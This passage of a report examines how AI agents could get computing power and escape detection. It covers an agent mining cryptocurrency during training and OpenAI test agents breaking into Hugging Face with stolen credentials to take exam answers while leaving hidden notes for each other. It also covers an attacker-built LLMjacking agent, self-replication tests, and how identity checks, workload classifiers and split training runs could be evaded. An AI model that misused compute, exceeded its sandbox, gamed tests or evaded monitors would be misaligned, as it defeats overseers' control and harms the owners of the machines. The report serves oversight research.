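Measurements of the GPUs might also have caught the mining. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier first separates AI work from other work, so a miner would stand out on GPUs reserved for AI. An agent that secretly ran or fine-tuned its own model on ROME's training system would not stand out, because its developers were doing the same two kinds of work there. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on tasks, and *Let It Flow* cites research estimating that this stage accounts for roughly 70% of the total cost. ROME's training system also moves GPUs back and forth between running the model and updating it.

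The firewall could identify the servers involved but not who or what was responsible. The record of the agent's commands showed that it was the agent, not an intruder as the team had first guessed. Companies therefore have good reason to keep such records where their agents can't change them.

### Whether the agent intended to mine

The team calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of training. An instrumental action is a step towards some other goal, but it is hard to see what goal the mining served. The training rewarded ROME for completing its tasks, and mining did not help it complete them. Each attempt also ran in a separate sandbox, so the agent would have had little chance to spend what it earned.

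A more modest explanation is that ROME imitated instructions for setting up a miner, which are common online. The team built its tasks partly from more than 20,000 code repositories and from commands people posted in developer forums. Reinforcement learning also leads an agent to try many actions, useful or not. ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 included mining, a million attempts would include 100 cases of it.

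The payout address would help decide between these explanations, because a miner has to tell the pool where to send the coins. If ROME copied an address from a tutorial, it was probably imitating. If it created a wallet and stored the key somewhere it could reach later, that would be strong evidence of a plan. The team doesn't say where the address came from. An outsider could also have planted instructions in files that ROME read. The team later prepared training examples with planted instructions like these, but it doesn't suggest that such instructions caused the mining.

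Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports experiments in which agents built on publicly available models began to act like hackers. It lists apparent causes including broad freedom to act, cues and obstacles in the agent's surroundings, and agents influencing one another. Most of these causes lie in the agent's situation, which fits the more modest reading of ROME, although Irregular studied different agents.

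Whether ROME had a purpose in mining matters mainly for predicting future cases. An agent that mined out of imitation would have no reason to hide it, and the team describes no attempt at disguise. An agent that wanted computing power for some purpose would do better not to mine, because mining is the misuse providers recognise best. Such an agent would probably be much harder to catch than ROME was.

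### An agent that people built to steal

The agent that the security firm Symantec described in October 2026 also installs miners, but people designed it to do so. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer, the agent's operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a model to carry it out. The prompt contained instructions to look for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install miners. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included definitions of about 74 tools.

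This is a form of LLMjacking in which the stolen model plans the attack. The victims are the owners of the stolen models, who pay for the computing, and the owners of the machines that the agent's tools break into and mine on.

The attack presents little that is new to owners of the mining machines. A day after the prompt arrived, a request from another address delivered a script that installs XMRig, the program that Google's scanner already recognises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) adds that the script hides the miner and erases logs. That would hinder a search inside the machine, but not a scan from the hypervisor or a check of the network traffic.

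Owners of a hijacked model are more likely to notice this kind of attack than a thief who only wants a chatbot. Every step of the attack needs at least one request to the model, and the requests have to include the model's instructions, so anyone who read them would see orders to infect machines. At one step every ten seconds, 100,000 steps would take more than 11 days, which is ample time to notice. But the targets include servers that their owners left open by default, and those owners probably don't read the requests.

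Symantec captured the agent's instructions but didn't observe the agent working, because the decoy never ran the tools. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec doesn't say how many attackers or victims there were. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but most were probes and attempts to use stolen keys. According to a Russian summary by iXBT Live, Symantec has no evidence that the tool has been used in large-scale attacks.

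The agent was following its operators' instructions, although TechRadar called it rogue in a headline and the operators named its autonomous mode "Skynet". The case is evidence of what thieves want to automate, but it is not evidence about whether an AI system would take computing power unprompted.

### How long OpenAI's agents went unnoticed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that it was measuring the models' hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

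The agents were trying to score well on a test called ExploitGym. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as believing that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Those solutions were the only customer content the agents reached, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*.

The agents used other people's computing without permission during the attack. They found a coding environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and they ran commands and coordinated the attack from there. They also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, using one account to relay their traffic and another to store data. They used too little computing to set off most of the detectors in this report. A small coding environment running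 for a few days would hardly change a bill, and the agents did not need a mining pool, a GPU or a copy of a model on those machines.

The trouble began two months earlier, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which sets out the dates that OpenAI gave at Black Hat, a security conference. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that was impossible without internet access and attacked Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. The attack failed, but the agent found that it could save files there. A few days later, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and began to write their own, and by late June agents could run commands on the store.

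The table gives the time between each act and its discovery. It uses Willison's dates and two accounts of the report that OpenAI published in August: Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Washenko's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| What the agents did | When | When someone noticed | Who noticed, and how | Source |
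|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes for each other in OpenAI's package store | From mid-May | May | People at OpenAI | Willison, Washenko |
| Ran commands on the package store | From 26 June | 4 July | OpenAI, when the store failed under the load | Willison |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face, which cut off their access | OpenAI |
| The same break-in, as seen from OpenAI | From 8 July | 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool, which flagged unusual identity-related requests | Fortune |
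| Used accounts on four outside services | During the same attack | After 20 July | OpenAI, while reviewing the incident | The Hacker News |
| Mined on training GPUs (ROME) | No date given | No date given | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, from internal probing and mining-like traffic | *Let It Flow* |

Hugging Face stopped the agents about two and a half days after they entered its systems. OpenAI, where the agents came from, had no alert for eight days after the entry, and by then the attack was over. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs covering four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour. At that rate, an alert one day after the first action would have come after nearly 4,000 actions.

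The store's failure on 4 July was an accidental sign of the intrusion, much like the slow web server that reveals a miner. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the failure led to an internal investigation, which showed that agents had compromised the store. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw, but within days agents got out through a different flaw. A miner can likewise return when a responder closes only one way in.

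Some people at OpenAI had noticed the agents' activity in May, but this did not lead anyone to stop the agents before July. Washenko reports that the people who dealt with the outage didn't know that agents were communicating, although according to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the messages at that point.

Tracing the attack to its source was also slow. Cyber Daily reports that when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible but said that the model was "still not known". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on 16 or 17 July (accounts differ). According to Willison, OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. Fortune dates the evidence to 20 July, the day after the internal alert.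 The Record says it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis, which used an AI model it ran itself.

The agents' use of identities and permissions triggered the alert of 19 July. Like the control-plane alerts for miners, this kind of alert could detect an AI system trying to get GPUs as well as one trying to get test answers, provided that someone watches the accounts the agents can use.

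OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It made that judgment afterwards, about a single known incident, so it doesn't show how often the guardrails would raise false alarms on thousands of agents being tested on finding security flaws.

OpenAI plans to monitor its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. At Black Hat it showed one agent's reasoning from the moment the agent found it had administrator rights, according to Axios. A monitor that read this text could have raised an alert well before the store failed. A cloud provider does not have this text when someone else runs a model on a rented machine, so the method mainly helps the company that runs the agent.

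As with the miners, all these dates come from incidents that someone discovered and chose to describe.

### Whether an agent could copy itself and keep running

OpenAI's agents gave commands to outside machines, but the model that chose the commands presumably kept running on OpenAI's hardware, where the company could switch it off. To survive a shutdown, an AI system would need a copy of its weights elsewhere and a machine to run them on.

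The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided self-replication into four abilities in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025): obtaining money or computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. It wrote 20 groups of tasks covering these abilities and tested five leading models on them.

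Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on nine counting only the hardest version of each task. The models could rent cloud machines and copy out weights that had only simple protection, but they had trouble passing providers' identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The researchers concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

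A model that succeeds at separate tasks may not be able to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 50% chance at each of the four steps and had to get all of them right the first time, it would succeed about 6% of the time. Repeated attempts would raise its chances, but each failure might alert someone.

The results are from spring 2025, and the models tested are now several generations old. Newer models seem to have gained some of the persistence that these lacked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept going for days, found places to work from and changed methods when one failed. However, many agents were working at once, and OpenAI supplied the computing power they ran on.

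Copying a model's weights to another system would create a large outbound transfer, which mining doesn't. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Sending that out at 100 megabytes a second would take nearly three hours, and a company could set an alert for any unexplained transfer of that size. Such a transfer would stand out less at a cloud provider, whose customers move large files every day.

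Neither the test nor the alert covers agents that operate without copying model weights. On 11 June, OpenAI began training another model, which could read the notes that earlier models had left in the package store, so it had access to what they had learned without anyone moving any weights. Symantec's agent uses whatever exposed model it can find. According to TechRadar, Symantec thinks the agent's tools for finding more leaked keys and open servers suggest it was designed to keep itself going, since each break-in could supply what it needs for the next. The owner of one hijacked model could cut off the agent's access, but the agent might already be using another model.

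## Workloads that are paid for: identity checks and providers' records

An AI system that runs on stolen machines can lose them as soon as an owner notices. If it pays to rent machines, or a person rents them on its behalf, there is no theft for an owner to notice. Cost alerts and workload classifiers wouldn't help, so the provider would have to notice something wrong with the customer. Some cryptocurrency miners got their computing by signing up under false pretences, and their cases are evidence of how well providers do this.

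### Miners who posed as customers

Morin (2022), in *The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions*, described a scheme that Sysdig named PurpleUrchin. The miners used free trial accounts on GitHub, Heroku and other services that build and run programmers' software. A follow-up from Unit 42, part of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, is titled *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*. It attributes the scheme to a group based in South Africa that Unit 42 calls Automated Libra. Unit 42 traced the activity back to August 2019 and counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku.

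At its peak in November 2022, the group created three to five GitHub accounts a minute. A program opened a web browser, filled in the form and solved the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. In this one, the user had to pick the picture of a spiral galaxy. Using only free image-editing tools and no AI model, the program inverted the colours of each picture, measured how lopsided the spread of red values was, and chose the picture with the lowest score. It then collected GitHub's confirmation code from a Gmail inbox and set up the mining jobs. Unit 42 didn't measure how often the CAPTCHA trick worked, but it probably worked well, given the number of accounts.

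Unit 42 also found unpaid bills and believes the group opened some accounts with fake or stolen credit cards. One of the largest debts it found was only $190, which is hardly worth a provider's time to pursue. But accounts like these would be of little use for running a large AI model, which needs several GPUs with fast connections between them. Getting those GPUs requires a more valuable account, which providers examine more closely.

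*Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, describes a 2019 indictment alleging that Ho Jun Jia got such accounts by using other people's names. He allegedly opened accounts with the identity and credit card details of a prominent video-game developer in California, then persuaded providers to give him more computing power and let him pay later. Between October 2017 and February 2018, according to the indictment, he ran up more than $5 million in unpaid charges and was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, and while they paid, the account looked to AWS like that of a well-known customer in good standing.

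Charles Parks invented a training company and signed up with cloud providers using email addresses from two firms he actually ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the providers asked him about "questionable data usage" and his growing unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. The department doesn't say what made the data usage questionable. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York adds in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) that the providers had agreed to defer his bills.

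Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports allegations that Parks had five accounts at one provider and twice began using a new one within a day of the provider suspending the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The indictment, as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M* (2024), says that he started tens of thousands of GPU machines at that provider. That provider lost more than $2.5 million and the other more than $969,000, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*.

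Prosecutors charged Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Parks's thin cover story worked for eight months, even though he wasn't paying, which gave the providers a reason to keep asking questions. A customer who paid on time would face fewer questions, and a language model could answer them at least as fluently as Parks did.

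### What providers know about their customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers already record, based on published privacy policies and interviews with six companies. It focuses on customers who train the most powerful AI models, but providers keep the same records on smaller customers.

| Record | Do providers keep it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
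|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address, device, language | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of machines, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing the program, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each AI chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
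| Code, data and model | No, by design | Not applicable |

A billing record is almost impossible to fake, but it would look the same for a rogue AI and a start-up that each rented the same machine for a month. The customer's name and address would distinguish them, but those are among the easiest details to fake.

An identity check, which banks call "know your customer", makes it harder for customers to fake their identity. The provider asks for evidence such as a government identity document, a company's tax number or a bank account. For high-risk customers, banks also find out who ultimately owns or controls the company, sometimes by commissioning an intelligence report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do the same for customers who rent enough computing to train a leading AI model. This would be affordable because there are few such customers.

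Checking documents would have made it impractical for miners to open 130,000 accounts. A phone call to the video-game developer's office might have exposed Ho on the first day. With Parks, linking his accounts would have helped, because a provider that knew he controlled all five could have refused him the next one after a suspension.

An identity check would help much less against a person who rents GPUs for an AI system under their own name and with their own money. The documents are genuine, the payment clears, and the person controls the account. The check shows who is responsible for the account but not who decides what the machines do. Without such a person, an AI system would have to pass the check itself. The models tested in *RepliBench* in 2025 had trouble with that step, though a forged document or a paid stand-in might be enough.

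### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments regulate AI through cloud providers, much as they use banks to fight money laundering and airlines to check passengers. Providers would keep AI companies' models and data secure and have three other jobs.

As a record keeper, the cloud provider would record how much computing each customer used and give that information to the authorities when the law required it. As a verifier, it would check customers' identities and whether their computing use matched what they had declared. As an enforcer, it would slow, limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

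To verify workloads, the provider first lists the few types of machine that can train a leading model efficiently. It measures known workloads on those machines and uses the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who want these machines must prove their identity and declare what they will use them for. The provider then compares each declaration with measurements of the customer's workload and investigates if they disagree or the classifier's result is uncertain. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

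Comparing what Parks declared with what his accounts did would probably have caught him. A training company with 10,000 students would have sent lessons to thousands of addresses, with more traffic by day than by night. Parks's mining would have shown neither pattern.

A rogue AI could truthfully declare that it runs an openly available model to write software, and the measurements would be consistent with this. It would only have to lie about who the work is for, which power use and network traffic don't reveal.

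Enforcement has a similar gap. Providers can close an account at any time. Heim and colleagues also want them to be able to disable a particular AI system, such as one that spreads like a computer worm, but consider this impossible at present unless the provider looks at the customer's code or data. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), an earlier proposal, would not require providers to look at either, because a customer's order already states how much computing they want. But the paper acknowledges that providers can rarely verify what customers plan to do with the machines.

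### How little one copy needs

The proposal concentrates on very large customers, and a rogue AI that only wanted to keep running could be a small one. Take an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek-V3. At one byte per weight it takes up 671 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need

671 ÷ 141 ≈ 4.8,

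or five GPUs, plus some room for the text the model is working on. A standard machine with eight H200s is more than enough. Eight of the older H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, are slightly too small, but they have plenty of room if the user rounds the weights to half a byte each.

Rahman and Tajdari used cloud machines with up to eight GPUs for their study of hidden training, and many customers rent similar machines. By contrast, Heim and colleagues estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

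| Use | GPUs at once | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari's whole study | Up to 8 | About 117 |
| One copy of the 671-billion-weight model for 30 days | 8 | 5,760 |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | About 60,000 | About 130 million |

Eight H100s running continuously would take about 1,850 years to reach the threshold, so a provider that checked only customers near the threshold would never check this customer.

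The spending wouldn't stand out either. In the break-in that Sysdig described, the intruder started a GPU machine that cost $32.77 an hour, or about $790 a day and $23,600 a month. Parks used about $14,400 of computing a day, enough for 18 such machines.

A provider's records are more useful once someone else has raised the alarm. Suppose a developer discovers that someone copied its model's weights to an outside address on 3 March. A provider has 5,000 customers who rent eight-GPU machines. If 200 of them started a new machine in the following week, and 30 of those had opened their accounts that month, the provider has 30 customers to call first. Identity checks make those calls worthwhile because they link each account to a person. An accomplice who opened an account a year earlier would not be on the list, nor would one who used another provider.

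### The American rule on foreign customers

In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required cloud providers to identify foreign customers who train very large models and report them to the Department of Commerce. In January 2024 the department proposed rules to carry this out. The rules would require American providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to run identification programmes covering all their foreign customers and to report foreign training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

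A committee that advises the president on telecommunications security objected to the plan to identify every foreign customer, arguing that it would do little against hackers, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive. Heim and colleagues preferred to check only the largest customers, including American ones.

The rule was still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote about it in March 2024. In January 2025, as Rahman and Tajdari note, the government rescinded the order that had called for providers to report training runs.

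Even in full force, the rule would do little about a rogue AI that pays for its computing. It wouldn't cover an account in the name of an American helper. A foreign helper would have to show identification, but the provider would have nothing to report, because running a finished model isn't training. The government could make providers block foreign customers with a record of malicious hacking, but it would have no explicit power to block a customer because a model might be dangerous later.

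### Training split between providers

A rogue AI would need far more computing power to train a new model than to run an existing one. It could still look like a small customer to each provider by splitting the work among several. Governance researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into smaller ones so that the bank doesn't report it.

A developer can split training across providers by having several groups of GPUs each train a copy of the same model on different data and combine their results from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, whose groups exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Developers can lengthen the intervals to make the pattern of exchanges harder to recognise. A provider might still notice how much data a group of machines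 sends and to which addresses, but it would see only its own part of the training run.

Seferis and Fist nevertheless argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that detection can work. They derive a detection method from realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can measure, test it against a range of ways a developer might split or alter the work, and report that it detects them efficiently.

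Rahman and Tajdari point out that this works only if each provider can reliably tell what kind of work its own GPUs are doing. If customers can disguise training as something else, providers have nothing to add up. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43% of the training in their hardest test, where the evader knew how the classifier worked. If four providers each reported only the training that such a classifier flagged, their combined total would reach a legal threshold only when the real run was 2.3 times the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that classifiers become less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers.

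The providers also have to share what they find. A customer could train a model for a month at one provider, then move the half-trained model to the next, so that no provider's total reached the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record how fast a customer computes as well as how much, since the speed would reveal a large run even if each part were short. Providers already exchange some information with other companies to prevent fraud, so a channel exists. But a customer who is refused can still go to a provider in a country that doesn't take part.

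Sharing measurements would not help providers find copies of a trained model, because ten copies at ten providers don't have to exchange anything and each would look like one small customer. To connect them, the providers would have to notice a shared payment card, owner or contact address. A careful helper could use different details for each copy, though ten convincing identities are harder to obtain than one.

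### Where no provider is watching

All of these proposals assume that a cloud provider owns the machines and wants to know who is using them. An AI system can also run on machines whose owner isn't a cloud provider and doesn't want to know who is using them.

Small companies that rent out GPUs fall outside a scheme designed for the few providers that can host the training of a leading model. They have less money to spend on identity checks, and a customer who wants eight GPUs doesn't need a large provider. Unit 42 found that PurpleUrchin's miners similarly preferred traditional hosting companies that had branched out into cloud services, such as Togglebox.

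Model servers that their owners have left open to the internet don't require an account. The agent that Symantec caught sends its requests to any such server it can find. If the owner rents the server from a cloud provider, the provider has a record of the owner, a genuine customer who has done nothing wrong. If the server is in the owner's office, there is no cloud provider to keep records.

Machines that an AI system's helper buys outright are the hardest to see, because nobody else has measurements of them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who go further and train leading models on hardware scattered outside large data centres. It concludes that the most effective countermeasures are chip tracking, whistleblower protection programmes, limits on the memory and speed of unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work.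 It also concludes that monitoring internet traffic or capping the bandwidth of AI data centres would achieve little, because a determined developer can get around both.

Chip tracking would probably not cover the smallest of these set-ups. Eleven RTX 5090s, which are gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold the 671-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight. The model would run slowly because the cards have no fast link between them. According to Rahman and Tajdari, proposals for governing AI hardware generally don't cover consumer cards.
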